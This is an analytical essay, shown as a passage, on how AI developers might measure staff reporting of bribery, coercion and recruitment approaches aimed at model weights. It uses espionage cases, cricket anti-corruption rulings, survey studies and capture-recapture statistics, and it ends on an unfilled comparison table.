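Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended giving staff a short list of serious behaviours that they must report. ODNI's *Personnel Security* page now has such a list, limited to behaviours that require "little or no speculation". That should reduce doubt about when to report a colleague, but recognising the early stages of a recruitment approach takes a good deal of speculation, and a list doesn't make staff less afraid of the security office. In 2019, experts were still telling PERSEREC that the reporting policy needed clarifying and that agencies did too little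 to hold people accountable for ignoring it.

### How much goes unreported?

Estimates of how readily people report co-workers vary enormously with what researchers count. In one survey that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, four-fifths of the public said they would report a co-worker who broke security rules. Security managers, who see the reports that arrive, rated co-workers' willingness to provide information at 3.2 out of 10 and supervisors' at 5.8. When Defense Department investigators interviewed co-workers for a reinvestigation, they learned something relevant in only 1% of cases, compared with 16% of cases in which they spoke to ex-spouses. Some of the co-workers who provided nothing relevant presumably had nothing to tell, since most people who undergo a reinvestigation haven't done anything wrong.

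A 1992 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which Wood and Marshall-Mies also describe, is more useful because it asked government employees separately what they had seen and whether they had reported it. Of 13,432 respondents, 281 had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, and 35% of them reported it. Of the 23 who had seen someone accept a bribe or kickback, 78% reported it. People seem much more willing to report serious misconduct, though with so few witnesses, the true reporting rate for bribery could plausibly be between 58% and 90%.

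The 78% figure is for employees who witness bribery, and it may not hold for those who are offered a bribe themselves. Reporting is easier for a witness in one respect, because a witness has not had to turn down any money and has nothing to confess. But a witness has to accuse someone from work, which is harder than accusing a stranger, as the target of a bribe often can. The survey does not show which difference matters more. Witnesses also have a realistic fear of retaliation. Among everyone in the survey who reported fraud, waste or abuse of any kind, two-fifths said they had suffered reprisal or been threatened with it.

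In *Personnel Security Underreporting* (2019), Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues used official data rather than what people said about themselves. They took events such as arrests and positive drug tests from five datasets and looked for a matching incident in the Defense Department's security records. Between 65% and 99% of events had no match, depending on the type of event and the matching method. The range was 91% to 98% for positive drug tests and 66% to 73% for criminal investigations.

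These percentages don't measure how many employees would hide an approach. A military laboratory had recorded each failed drug test, so somebody in authority already knew about it. In many cases one office must have failed to tell another, as would happen if Ruth told her manager about the consultancy and he never passed it on. People also have a more obvious reason to hide a failed drug test than a refused bribe, because refusing a bribe isn't wrong. The study is better evidence that people in an organisation can know about an event that never reaches its security records.

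### The cricketer who kept quiet

Professional sport is a closer comparison, because criminals who want to fix matches have to recruit players. Cricket and tennis require players to report corrupt approaches, so a player can refuse an offer and still break the rules by not reporting it. Under Article 2.4.4 of the International Cricket Council's anti-corruption code, a player must give the council's investigators "full details of any approaches or invitations" to take part in corruption.

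In October 2019 the council (ICC) banned Shakib Al Hasan, Bangladesh's captain, for two years, with one year suspended, after he accepted three charges under that article. According to *Bangladesh skipper handed lengthy ban by ICC*, two of the approaches came during a tournament with Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe in January 2018. The third concerned an Indian Premier League match that April.

Shakib seems to have turned down a blacklisted bookmaker without telling the ICC. Geo Super's *Shakib handed 2 year ban for not reporting bookies approach* attributes this account to the Bangladeshi newspaper Samakal. The charges support it, since all three were for failing to disclose an approach, not for fixing a match. Investigators had spoken to him in January and August 2019, so they had a fair chance to find out if he had done anything worse.

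Shakib Al Hasan must have known the rule, because he had reported an earlier approach in 2008 or 2009, according to The Cricketer's *Shakib Al Hasan banned after breaching anti-corruption code*. A decade later, he kept quiet about three others. A 2009 measure of his willingness to report would therefore have wrongly predicted his behaviour in 2018. In DW's *Bangladeshi cricketer says he 'learnt his lesson'* (2020), he said he regretted not reporting the offers.

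The ICC probably learned of the three approaches by investigating Deepak Aggarwal, the man who made them. The Quint quotes the ICC describing him as someone its anti-corruption unit already knew and suspected of involvement in corruption. If so, the approaches were known independently of Shakib, which makes them much better evidence about reporting than anything he might have volunteered. They still don't give a reporting rate for cricketers, or even for Shakib. Nobody knows how many other people approached him over a career of more than 14 years, and the ICC publicised his case because he had broken the rule.

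### Why an engineer is not a cricketer

A cricketer can usually recognise a corrupt approach more easily than an engineer can. If a stranger asks him to bowl badly, or wants to know the team before the captain announces it, he can guess that someone is betting on the match. A stranger who asks an engineer for a paper on data-centre costs may have no hidden motive. An engineer's silence is therefore more likely than a cricketer's to mean that she hasn't recognised an approach.

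Cricket can also threaten a harsher punishment. The ICC can ban a player from the whole sport, but an AI developer can only dismiss an engineer, who may find a job at a competitor within weeks. The closest equivalent to a ban is losing a security clearance, which most staff at AI companies don't have. Shakib's ban was also very public, so other players have had good reason since 2019 to report anything suspicious. If reports in cricket have risen, part of the rise may be due to his ban rather than to more approaches.

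The main difference is probably in how outsiders learn that an approach went unreported. Match-fixers work in a fairly small world, where one specialised unit can follow a suspect from player to player. An AI company has no power to inspect a foreign recruiter's messages. The FBI or a networking site might tell it about an approach, but neither has to. A rule copied from cricket would still oblige engineers to report approaches, but the company would rarely catch anyone who ignored it.

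### Kevin Mallory reported his recruiter

An employee can also report an approach and still cooperate with the recruiter. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, travelled to Shanghai in March and April 2017 to meet Michael Yang, who said he worked for a think tank. Courthouse News reported that when Mallory returned to the United States, he contacted the CIA himself and said the Chinese had tried to recruit him.

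He then did much of what a security officer would want. ClearanceJobs' *Latest Espionage Arrest Centers Around Top Secret Texts* (2017), which summarises the FBI's affidavit, describes how he asked former colleagues to put him in touch with a government agency. He agreed to an FBI interview, showed agents a phone Yang had given him for secret communication, and demonstrated how to switch it to secure mode. The Department of Justice said he also told the FBI that he had judged Yang to be a Chinese intelligence officer.

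The part of the story he told about Yang was true, but in June 2018 a jury found that he had conspired to pass defence secrets to Chinese agents and had lied to the FBI. According to CBS News' *How a former CIA officer was caught betraying his country*, he had sent messages to his handler complaining about his pay and the risks he was taking. At trial he argued that he had thought Yang was a headhunter and had become suspicious only when Yang asked about future US policy towards China and whether he could get a job in the Trump administration.

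His reasons for going to the CIA are hard to judge. When he landed after the April trip, customs officers found $16,500 in his bags, although he had said he was carrying no more than $10,000. They also found the phone, which he called a present for his wife. If he approached the CIA after that search, he may have wanted to give an innocent explanation before anyone asked for one. He could also have been keeping his options open, or have sincerely wanted to help but not to give up the money.

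Only two of Mallory's four convictions stand, which limits what the verdict proves. The jury also convicted him of delivering defence information and of attempting to deliver it, but the trial judge set those two verdicts aside because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong place, according to the Department of Justice. In an opinion by Judge Niemeyer, the appeals court upheld the convictions for conspiring to transmit the information and for making false statements to the FBI. Mallory is serving a 20-year sentence.

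Mallory no longer worked for the government or held a clearance, so no employer would have counted his report among those from staff who resisted. But if he had still worked for the CIA, an official who recorded only that an officer had identified a Chinese spy and handed over the spy's phone would have counted him as resisting. The report was still valuable because it gave investigators the phone, and ClearanceJobs called his demonstration of it "the fatal mistake", so security teams have good reason to welcome reports even from people they don't entirely trust.

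### Jinchao Wei recognised a spy and told a friend

Jinchao Wei also saw what was happening, but he did not tell the authorities. He was a sailor with a security clearance who worked in the engine rooms of the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego. In February 2022, a man contacted him on social media, claiming to be a naval enthusiast who worked for a Chinese state shipbuilder. Prosecutors said that about a week later, Wei told a friend in the Navy that the approach was obviously espionage.

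The friend suggested that Wei delete the contact. Wei instead moved the conversation to a messaging app he believed was more secure. Over the next year and a half, he sold the man photographs of the ship, details of its movements and dozens of technical manuals for more than $12,000. A federal jury convicted him of espionage in August 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison in January 2026.

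Better training in how to recognise a fake enthusiast would not have helped, because Wei recognised him within days and made his decision afterwards. Such training can help people who fail to notice a fake recruiter, which is common among targets. Prosecutors' account of Wei's conversation with the friend is unusually good evidence that he understood before he decided. In most cases a spy can claim later that he was slow to understand, as Mallory did.

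The friend's advice would have kept the ship's secrets safe but left the Navy with no record of the approach. Much like Shakib, Wei would have refused and said nothing. The friend could have made a report too, but that would have meant informing on a fellow sailor who at that point had perhaps done nothing wrong. People in PERSEREC's focus groups found that kind of report hardest to make.

### Spies whom nobody had to recruit

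Some insiders betray their employer without being approached. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) studied 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Using public sources such as court papers and news reports, she classified 207 of them as volunteers or recruits.

| Period in which they began | Volunteers | Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | Recruited by a friend | Recruited by family |
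|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 (51%) | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 (64%) | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 (59%) | 16 | 8 | 3 |

Volunteers were the majority in every period. In the most recent one, a foreign intelligence service recruited 16 of the 66 people, about a quarter. A workforce that refused every approach from a foreign intelligence service could still have contained most of the other 50.

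One of the volunteers, Jeffrey Charlton, was an engineer at Lockheed who retired in 1989, unhappy with the terms on offer, and took classified documents about Navy stealth and anti-submarine programmes with him. He later tried to sell them for $100,000 to undercover FBI agents. Nothing in Herbig's account suggests that an outsider had asked him to take them. Counting any bribes he turned down while he worked at Lockheed would not have helped the company predict what he did when he left.

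Volunteers may be easier to catch than recruits, so the table may overstate their share of all spies. Many volunteers began by contacting a foreign embassy, even though the press has widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the most likely embassies. In the 1980s, when volunteers were most common, the authorities stopped 39% of offenders before they passed anything on. Recruits have professional handlers to help with secrecy, and some of the best-handled recruits have presumably never appeared in any study. Herbig also included people who leaked to journalists or broke export laws, so her percentages may not apply to a company whose main worry is the theft of model weights.

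It can be hard to tell a volunteer from a recruit. Robert Hoffman, a Navy submarine specialist, attracted the FBI's attention by visiting Belarus a few months before he retired and boasting online that he had dropped in on its president. The FBI sent him a letter from a fictitious Russian called Vladimir, offering money for his help. Hoffman agreed within hours. He had accepted a recruitment approach, but Herbig writes that he "volunteered his help", and his diary mentioned a need for money and a liking for the thrills of espionage. The FBI could stage this approach because it was investigating a particular suspect, a justification that an employer wanting to test everyone would not have.

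Recruits brought in by friends or relatives are also unlikely to appear in contact reports. They made up 11 of the 27 recruits in the latest period. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, met a businessman called Tai Shen Kuo at a country club in Louisiana. Kuo suggested that he write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, and paid him $800 to $1,500 for each. Fondren kept writing after he returned to work for the Pentagon and regained his Top Secret clearance, and some of the later papers contained classified information. To file a contact report, he would have had to name Kuo, who was his golfing companion and his consulting firm's only client.

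Kuo told his second source, a Pentagon weapons analyst called Gregg Bergersen, that the information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to China. A hidden FBI camera recorded Bergersen saying that he would go to jail if anyone found out, so he knew he was breaking the law. But he was wrong about which government was recruiting him. Even if he had reported the approach honestly, he would have named a friendly government, and a security officer might have treated the report as less urgent.

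### Why threats may produce the fewest reports

Most of the public evidence about recruitment concerns bribery, and very little of it concerns coercion. Herbig found that coercion was the only or main motive for five of the 68 spies who began before 1980, and for none of the 141 who began later. Counting minor motives as well, it played a part in 11 of the 209 cases.

Herbig attributes the decline to the disappearance of the two most common threats. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could harm the relatives of people who had moved to the West, but they lost that power after the Berlin Wall fell. Threats to reveal that someone was gay became less effective as American law and society grew more accepting. She adds that terrorist groups might make new threats of violence. A government that can reach an engineer's parents could also threaten to harm them today.

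The low numbers are somewhat reassuring, because caught spies have every reason to claim they were coerced. But the study includes only people whose espionage became public, so it leaves out anyone who refused a threat and suffered for it, and anyone who gave in and was never discovered.

Threats are also harder to report than bribes. An employee who refuses a bribe and reports it loses only the money. If a recruiter has threatened her brother in another country, refusing may put him in danger, and reporting may put him in more danger if the recruiter finds out. Her employer can cut off her access to the model weights within minutes, but it can't protect her brother, so she may reasonably decide that the security team can't help her.

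Blackmail poses a different problem because the victim usually has to reveal the secret to report the threat. A gay official in the 1950s who reported a blackmailer would have been telling his employer something that could get him fired. The threat later weakened because the secret did less damage, not because officials had become braver. An employer can weaken the threat in the same way by promising not to punish minor lapses that staff disclose when they report blackmail. It would have to keep the promise, because one dismissal would persuade everyone else to stay quiet.

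The legal duty to report is also weakest for blackmail and coercion. SEAD 3 covers both, but Dickerhoof and colleagues point out that a failure to report blackmail is hard to identify unless a friend or confidant mentions it during a reinvestigation. A frightened employee may not have told anyone.

Suppose outsiders approach 100 employees, offering money to 90 and threatening 10. Half of those offered money report it, but only one of those threatened does. The security team receives 46 reports, of which one mentions a threat, so threats seem to make up about 2% of approaches when they make up 10%. If everyone refuses the money but five people give in to the threats, all five could be among the nine who didn't report them. The team might then spend its next training day on refusing bribes, even though only the threats had worked.

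## How could reports be turned into a measure of resistance?

An employer that received 11 contact reports last year knows that its staff spoke up 11 times. To judge their resistance, it also needs to know how many approaches outsiders made and what happened to the ones nobody reported. Multiplying the steps together gives the number of reports to expect:

expected reports = approaches × share recognised × share of those refused × share of those reported

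Each share is a fraction of the approaches that passed the previous step, so the share refused is a share of recognised approaches only. An employer can therefore multiply the shares without assuming that the steps are independent. It would need that assumption if it took a share from another source, such as a survey in which 95% of all staff said they would refuse a bribe. The people who recognise approaches may be more careful than their colleagues and refuse more often.

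The formula covers only reports from people who recognised an approach and refused it. It leaves out false alarms and people like Kevin Mallory, who reported his recruiter but had conspired to give him secrets.

### Two companies with 11 reports each

Alder and Birch are invented AI developers. Each received 11 contact reports last year, all about real approaches.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
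| Approaches | 40 | 13 |
| Recognised | 24 (60%) | 12 (92%) |
| Recognised and refused | 22 (92% of 24) | 12 (100% of 12) |
| Refused and reported | 11 (50% of 22) | 11 (92% of 12) |
| Reporting rate | 28% | 85% |

Two people at Alder took the money and 11 refused without telling anyone. Nobody at Birch knowingly accepted, and only one person refused without reporting it. Each company's security team has only 11 reports, so neither team can see any of this.

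Even if the companies knew their reporting rates, those rates would be a poor guide to resistance. Birch's rate is three times Alder's, but staff at both companies refused nearly every approach they recognised. Most of the gap comes from approaches that Alder's staff refused without reporting and from the 16 that they never recognised. Some of those 16 employees may have been too busy to reply, while others may have written a paper for a fake consultancy. Alder's staff turned down 38 of 40 approaches (95%) if all 16 happened to decline, but only 22 (55%) if none did.

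The number of approaches can also vary for reasons that have little to do with the staff. In *A Police Administrator Looks at Police Corruption*, McCarthy recalls that nobody approached him about a bribe in 27 years with the New York police, although corruption was everywhere in the department. He says fear or lack of opportunity, more than virtue, may have kept him honest. Yet he also recalls that when he was new, detectives told him a union official he had ticketed wanted to give him a "hat", a tip that usually came with an unspoken understanding. He never went to meet the official. An outsider's offer is still an approach when colleagues pass it on, so he arguably received at least one.

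### Why more reports don't solve the problem

Statisticians who study injuries and diseases have the same difficulty. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual model, in which the average number of reports equals the average number of events times the probability that someone reports each event. From report totals alone, including DCSA's, a statistician can't tell many events with a low reporting rate from few events with a high one. A model that assumes people report everything can always fit the data.

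An employer might try to separate the number of approaches from the rate of reporting by comparing teams. It could guess that conference travel brings more approaches and that training makes staff more likely to report them, then see how the number of reports varies with each. Brennan and colleagues simulated a simple version of this, with 50 observations, one factor that affected the number of events and another that affected reporting. They couldn't tell whether the second factor raised or lowered reporting, however strong its true effect was. A real company would probably do worse, because the staff who travel most may also get the most training, which would make the two effects even harder to separate.

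Information from outside the reports helps correct for under-reporting. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which covers tuberculosis in Brazil, describes two kinds, a set of counts known to be complete and prior knowledge about the reporting rate. According to *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019), a single informative estimate of the overall reporting rate can be enough. An AI developer starts with neither kind, so it would have to collect new information.

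### Why almost every report is a refusal

Reports are even less informative about the refusal rate, because the people who accept have a reason to keep quiet. Let *q* be the share of recognised approaches that staff refuse, *s* the share of refusals they report, and *t* the share of acceptances they report. The share of reports that come from people who refused is

*qs* ÷ (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*t*)

If *t* is close to zero, the result is close to 1 for almost any value of *q*. For example, if a workforce refuses 95% of the approaches it recognises, and half of those who refuse make a report but only one in 100 of those who accept do, refusals make up 99.9% of its reports. If the workforce refuses only 60%, with the same reporting habits, refusals still make up 98.7% of its reports.

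Eleven reports are too few to reveal a difference that small. If the reports are independent, the chance that all 11 come from people who refused is 99% in the strong workforce and 86% in the weak one. So if a company announced that every employee who reported a bribe had turned it down, readers would learn almost nothing about how many of its staff take bribes.

### Starting from approaches known some other way

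To measure resistance, an employer would first identify approaches from a source other than staff reports, such as messages that a networking site has traced to a fake recruiter, and then check how many of them its staff had already reported. Cricket's investigators worked in this order when they went from a suspected fixer to Shakib Al Hasan.

If the employer knows of ten such approaches and staff reported four, its best estimate of the reporting rate is 40%. Because ten is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 12% to 74%. *Metaprop*, a paper on statistical software, describes the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method used to calculate this interval. If the true rate were 12%, there would be a 2.5% chance of four or more reports out of ten, and if it were 74%, there would be a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at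 least 95% of the time. With 40 reports out of 100 known approaches, the interval would shrink to between 30% and 50%.

The calculation assumes that every approach has the same chance of being reported and that one report doesn't affect another. Ten messages from one fake recruiter to one team would break the second assumption, because the first engineer to get suspicious might warn everyone else. The employer would then have closer to one independent observation than ten.

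The interval also accounts only for chance variation in a small sample, not for bias in which approaches the employer found out about. A networking site can detect a recruiter who sends hundreds of messages, but not a woman who approaches staff at a gym. If the employer learned of these ten approaches through such a site, the 40% would be a reporting rate for online messages, and the rate for approaches in person could be quite different.

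The employer also needs to record when the employee reported each approach and how the FBI learned of it. An engineer who reports a recruiter only after the FBI has warned her about him should count as not having reported. If the FBI knows about an approach only because the employee told it, the approach isn't independently known and the employer should leave it out of the measure.

Dividing the number of reported approaches by the reporting rate gives a rough estimate of the total. If staff reported 11 approaches and the rate is 40%, the total is about 27 or 28, but it could be as low as 15 or as high as 90 given the interval around the rate.

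When an employer knows of approaches independently of staff reports, it can also study refusal directly. If the four people who reported did refuse, staff refused at least four of the ten approaches and possibly all ten. The employer can then investigate the other six. If the site's records show that three of those six targets never replied, the minimum rises to seven. Even a few such inquiries would be more informative about resistance than many more ordinary contact reports, because they include people who did not want to come forward.

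### Estimating the approaches nobody has found

Biologists use a related method, capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many already have marks. If few do, the lake must contain many more fish than they have caught. With people, two lists of names take the place of the two catches. The estimated total is

*N* = *n₁* × *n₂* ÷ *m*

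where *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers on the two lists and *m* is the number on both. Suppose an employer has 11 approaches from contact reports and ten from outside sources, with four on both lists. The estimate is 11 × 10 ÷ 4, or 27.5. This is the same answer as before, because both calculations assume that staff reported the same share of all approaches as of the ones outsiders knew about. The two lists contain 17 different approaches between them, so about ten more are on neither.

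Epidemiologists already use estimated totals to check how well doctors report diseases. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* divides the number of reported cases by an estimate of the true number made from two lists. An employer would calculate a reporting rate for recruitment approaches in the same way.

The method has also produced a politically important number, the British government's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims of modern slavery. Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, constructed it using six lists from police, charities and other bodies, which named only 2,744 people. Silverman later found that a small proportion of the possible statistical models gave rather different answers, depending on how they treated links between the lists.

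*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026), which uses the method to estimate deaths in Gaza, sets out four assumptions behind the two-list formula. The population must stay the same while both lists are compiled, every member must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, the lists must be independent, and they must be matched without mistakes.

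An employer could roughly satisfy the first condition by using the same year for both lists. Matching entries across the lists is harder, because a recruiter may use one name on LinkedIn and another on the phone. If the security team missed one of the four matches, the estimate would rise from 27.5 to nearly 37.

### Why conspicuous approaches bias the total

The assumption that all recruitment approaches are equally likely to be detected is almost certainly false. Employees can easily recognise a clumsy message sent to 300 people, and a networking site can easily trace it. Both are more likely to miss a patient spy who befriends one engineer.

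Imagine 100 approaches, half of them clumsy and half subtle. Staff report 60% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the subtle ones, and outside sources independently find the same shares. Each list then has 35 approaches. Around 18 or 19 should appear on both lists, nearly all of them clumsy, and the formula gives a total of about 66 instead of 100. The employer would then think that its staff reported 53% of approaches, when the true figure is 35%.

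Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, proved that when some cases are more visible than others to both lists, the two-list estimate is always too low if the lists are large enough for chance not to matter. In one of their examples, the lists together catch 20% of cases and the estimate is five-ninths of the true total.

The estimated total could instead be too high if the approaches that staff notice tend to be ones that outsiders miss, because the overlap would then be too small. For example, employees are the best source on meetings at conferences, while a networking site is the best source on messages that people delete as spam. I expect the downward bias to be stronger for online approaches, because clumsy ones are easier for both staff and outsiders to notice, but no employer has published the data to check this.

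Lists can also depend on each other because one organisation tells another. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway, where a doctor who hears that the police and labour inspectors know of a workplace death may be more likely to record it as one. In the Tesla case, the company told the FBI about Kriuchkov, so a single report would have put him on both the company's list and the FBI's. Such referrals increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. An employer can reduce the problem by recording who learned of each approach first.

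A third list would help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, since dependence between two sources can't be detected from those two alone. In a model that Binette and Steorts examined, a third list reduced the bias considerably, but using six lists instead of three made little further difference. The estimates were still about half the true total, even with fairly small differences in visibility.

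They also tested the method on groups of slavery victims whose true number they knew. In one test, they estimated the number of victims on a list kept by British local authorities, which was 94, from the 40 who also appeared on other lists. Across such tests, a simple model that treated the lists as independent typically gave estimates about a quarter too low, and more elaborate models were not clearly better. That is respectable accuracy for a hidden population, but the test groups were small and excluded people who were on no list, who may be the hardest to count.

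For one AI developer with a few dozen approaches a year, capture-recapture is probably most useful as a warning. A small overlap between the developer's reports and an outside list suggests that it is missing many approaches, even if the estimated total is unreliable.

### How one success can outweigh 39 refusals

A workforce can refuse nearly every approach and still be unsafe. If each approach has a 2% chance of success, the chance that all 40 approaches to Alder fail is 0.98 to the power of 40, or about 45%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. At Birch, which had 13 approaches, that chance is about 23%. The staff are equally resistant in this example, so the difference comes entirely from the number of approaches.

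This calculation assumes that approaches succeed or fail independently. Successes may instead come in clusters, perhaps because one unhappy team is easy to recruit. For the same average number of successes, clustering lowers the chance of at least one, but makes a company that has one recruit more likely to have several. Recruiters may also learn from their failures, which would make later approaches more likely to succeed.

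To bring Alder's risk down to 5%, each approach could have only about a one in 780 chance of success. No company could demonstrate that from its own records. Even if Alder knew that 40 approaches had all failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it was below one in 780 would take more than 2,300 approaches without a success.

An employee who accepts a bribe may still fail to steal anything, because a colleague must approve the transfer or monitoring software detects it. A developer that wants a low risk of theft will therefore have to rely partly on such controls, however often its staff refuse bribes.

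### Speed and detail

Security teams could also measure how quickly staff report approaches. A fast report gives security teams time to warn colleagues and cut off access, and the Tesla employee reported within four days. But the average delay includes only people who reported, so it improves if the slowest employees stop reporting. A better measure is the share of independently known approaches that staff report within, say, a week, because it counts unreported approaches as failures.

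The employer would have to decide when to start counting the time taken to report. Kriuchkov first messaged his target 18 days before he mentioned malware, so counting from first contact would make an employee who reported the malware offer promptly look slow. The employer would also have to decide whom staff must tell for a report to count, since Joe Tidy told an editor days before he told the BBC's security team.

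A report that gives the recruiter's account name, the request and the employee's reply lets the security team weed out ordinary job offers and match the approach to an outside list. Such detail is weaker evidence of honesty, since few honest employees could give as much as Mallory gave the FBI. The amount of detail also depends heavily on the form, so a company that adds three questions will get fuller reports from the same staff.

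### Asking staff anonymously

Researchers have tried to measure police integrity without relying on reports. In *The Measurement of Police Integrity*, Klockars, Kutnjak Ivkovich and colleagues (2000) argue that official corruption figures mostly measure how hard an agency works against corruption. They instead gave 3,235 officers in 30 American agencies an anonymous questionnaire about 11 imaginary cases. Officers said how serious each case was, what punishment it deserved, and whether they would report a colleague who did it. Most said they would report a colleague who took a bribe, but not one who accepted free meals or ran a security business off duty. Answers differed substantially between agencies.

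An AI developer could adapt this by describing a consultancy that begins with a harmless paper and ends with questions about how staff get access to model weights. The answers would show when employees become suspicious and whether they think they would tell anyone. Nobody has to receive a fake bribe, so the survey avoids the main objection to staging one. However, employees would only be predicting their own behavior. Someone who ticks "definitely report" has not been offered half a million dollars, and may want to look good even in an anonymous survey.

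A company could also ask about real events, for example whether an employee has had an approach in the past year that she didn't report. Randomised response makes an honest answer safer. Each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands tails, and answers truthfully if it lands heads. No one can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession. About half the staff will say "yes" because of the coin, so the company can estimate the percentage who had an unreported approach by doubling the percentage of "yes" answers and subtracting 100. If 52% say "yes", the estimate is 4%.

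The protection makes the estimate much less precise. Say Alder has 1,000 employees, and 13 of them recognised an approach and didn't report it. The company should get about 507 "yes" answers, but it could easily get 30 more or fewer by chance. Its estimate could then be anywhere from zero to about 7%, when the true figure is 1.3%. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point either way would take about 38,000 respondents. The two employees who took bribes would be too few to detect against this random variation, and they might say "no" however the coin landed.

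In another technique, the unmatched count, the company randomly splits its staff into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list plus the sensitive one. People say only how many statements are true of them, and the difference between the two averages gives the share to whom the sensitive statement applies. This estimate is also much less precise than one from a direct question.

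For unreported approaches, an ordinary anonymous survey run by an outside firm might work better than either technique. Admitting that you deleted an odd message is only mildly embarrassing, so the extra protection the techniques offer may not justify the lost precision. No survey can count approaches that staff never recognised, and these were the largest group at Alder.

### What happens when reports become a target

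A manager who wants more reports might set a target of 50 a year, or give a bonus to the team that sends the most. Staff could easily comply by reporting messages from legitimate recruiters, which most engineers at AI companies presumably get plenty of. Alder could go from 11 reports to 50 by adding 39 ordinary job offers. Its reporting rate for real approaches would still be 28%, but the security team would have more than four times as many reports to read and might take longer to notice an important one.

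A target for low numbers would instead encourage staff to play down approaches. DNAinfo (2010), a New York news site, reported critics' claims that pressure to keep crime figures down led police officers to record crimes as less serious than they were. The police department had charged a Brooklyn precinct commander and four others in connection with fudged numbers. A security manager whose bonus depended on few reported approaches would have a similar reason to log a bribe offer as spam.

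One measure is the share of approaches known from outside sources that staff also reported. This is harder to inflate than the number of reports, because employees don't know which approaches an outside source has found, and reporting job offers won't raise the share. Managers could still cheat by leaving approaches that staff didn't report off the list of known ones, unless someone outside the company keeps the list.

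## Could an AI developer require reports, and could an outsider check them?

A US clearance holder accepts a duty to report contacts as a condition of access to secrets. ODNI calls this a "special and continuing" obligation, and anyone who ignores it can lose the clearance. An AI developer has no clearances to grant or withdraw, so it has to put the duty in a contract or a staff policy, and its usual sanctions are a warning or dismissal.

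A developer could copy part of the government's arrangement by making the duty to report a condition of access instead of employment. Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, would sign an agreement before getting a login for the servers that hold the model weights. If she then hid an approach, the company could cancel her login without sacking her. This would work less well for a researcher who is valuable to a spy because of what she already knows.

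An AI developer would still have less power to enforce reporting than the government has. Lying to an employer usually isn't a crime, and a private security team can't demand an employee's bank records. Lying to the FBI is a crime, and one of the convictions that Kevin Mallory failed to overturn was for doing so.

Press accounts of the leading AI developers describe precautions other than required reporting. Constantin reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. The 2026 security guidance that IANS describes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advises staff on avoiding trouble but doesn't require them to report it. Any of these companies could still require reports in contracts that outsiders haven't seen.

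### What security proposals ask for

Much of the current thinking goes back to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for AI developers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces that report's list of attacks, which includes bribes and extortion. RAND summarised the steps developers could take right away, including giving fewer people access to the weights and setting up insider threat programmes to detect and prevent harm by their own staff. Such a programme could include contact reports, but a company could also run one entirely on monitoring software. The industry's guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices*, also recommends programmes to detect insider threats.

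A later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), deals with contacts directly. It sets out what a developer would need to withstand the most capable states, and sorts jobs into five tiers by access to weights and critical systems. From the third tier up, staff would sign an access agreement that includes "foreign contact reporting" and restrictions on second jobs. The fourth tier adds notice of travel. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it, and no company has to adopt it.

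Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against such attackers and suggest that developers may need the government's help. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI companies hire facility security officers, who handle contact reports at defence contractors, and that the government formally sponsor clearances. Any engineer who got access to classified information this way would come under SEAD 3, so the government would be imposing the duty to report.

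In Europe, developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the code's security rules, signatories run background checks on people who could access unreleased weights. They also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. This training requirement falls short of a contact-reporting duty, since a course on spotting disgruntled colleagues might satisfy it.

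The same chapter calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check that precautions against insiders work, but the appendix doesn't explain what such a test involves. It could mean a questionnaire or the staged bribe that Europe's central bankers forbid. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the EU's AI Office. A developer that didn't want to tempt its own staff could therefore offer evidence from real approaches, though a count of reports wouldn't be enough to justify the change.

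### Report foreigners, or report requests?

A company could require staff to report every foreign contact, or to report anyone, of any nationality, who seeks secrets, access or concealment. Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE and SNL Reporting Requirements of Security Interest* (2026) combines elements of both. Sandia is a US nuclear weapons laboratory that a Honeywell subsidiary runs for the Department of Energy. Even staff without clearances must report "substantive contact" with any foreign national, which means a lasting relationship that involves sharing a lot of information or forming an emotional bond. They must also report foreign nationals whose requests might be attempts to exploit them or draw out information.

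Sandia's clearance holders must report attempted blackmail or enticement by anyone seeking protected information. The list for uncleared staff has no matching item. If an American offered an uncleared technician money for a password, the technician would have to work out that the offer came under a general heading such as "incidents of security concern".

Some of the cases described earlier show how differently the two designs work.

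| Contact | Every foreign contact | Requests for secrets, access or concealment |
|---|---|---|
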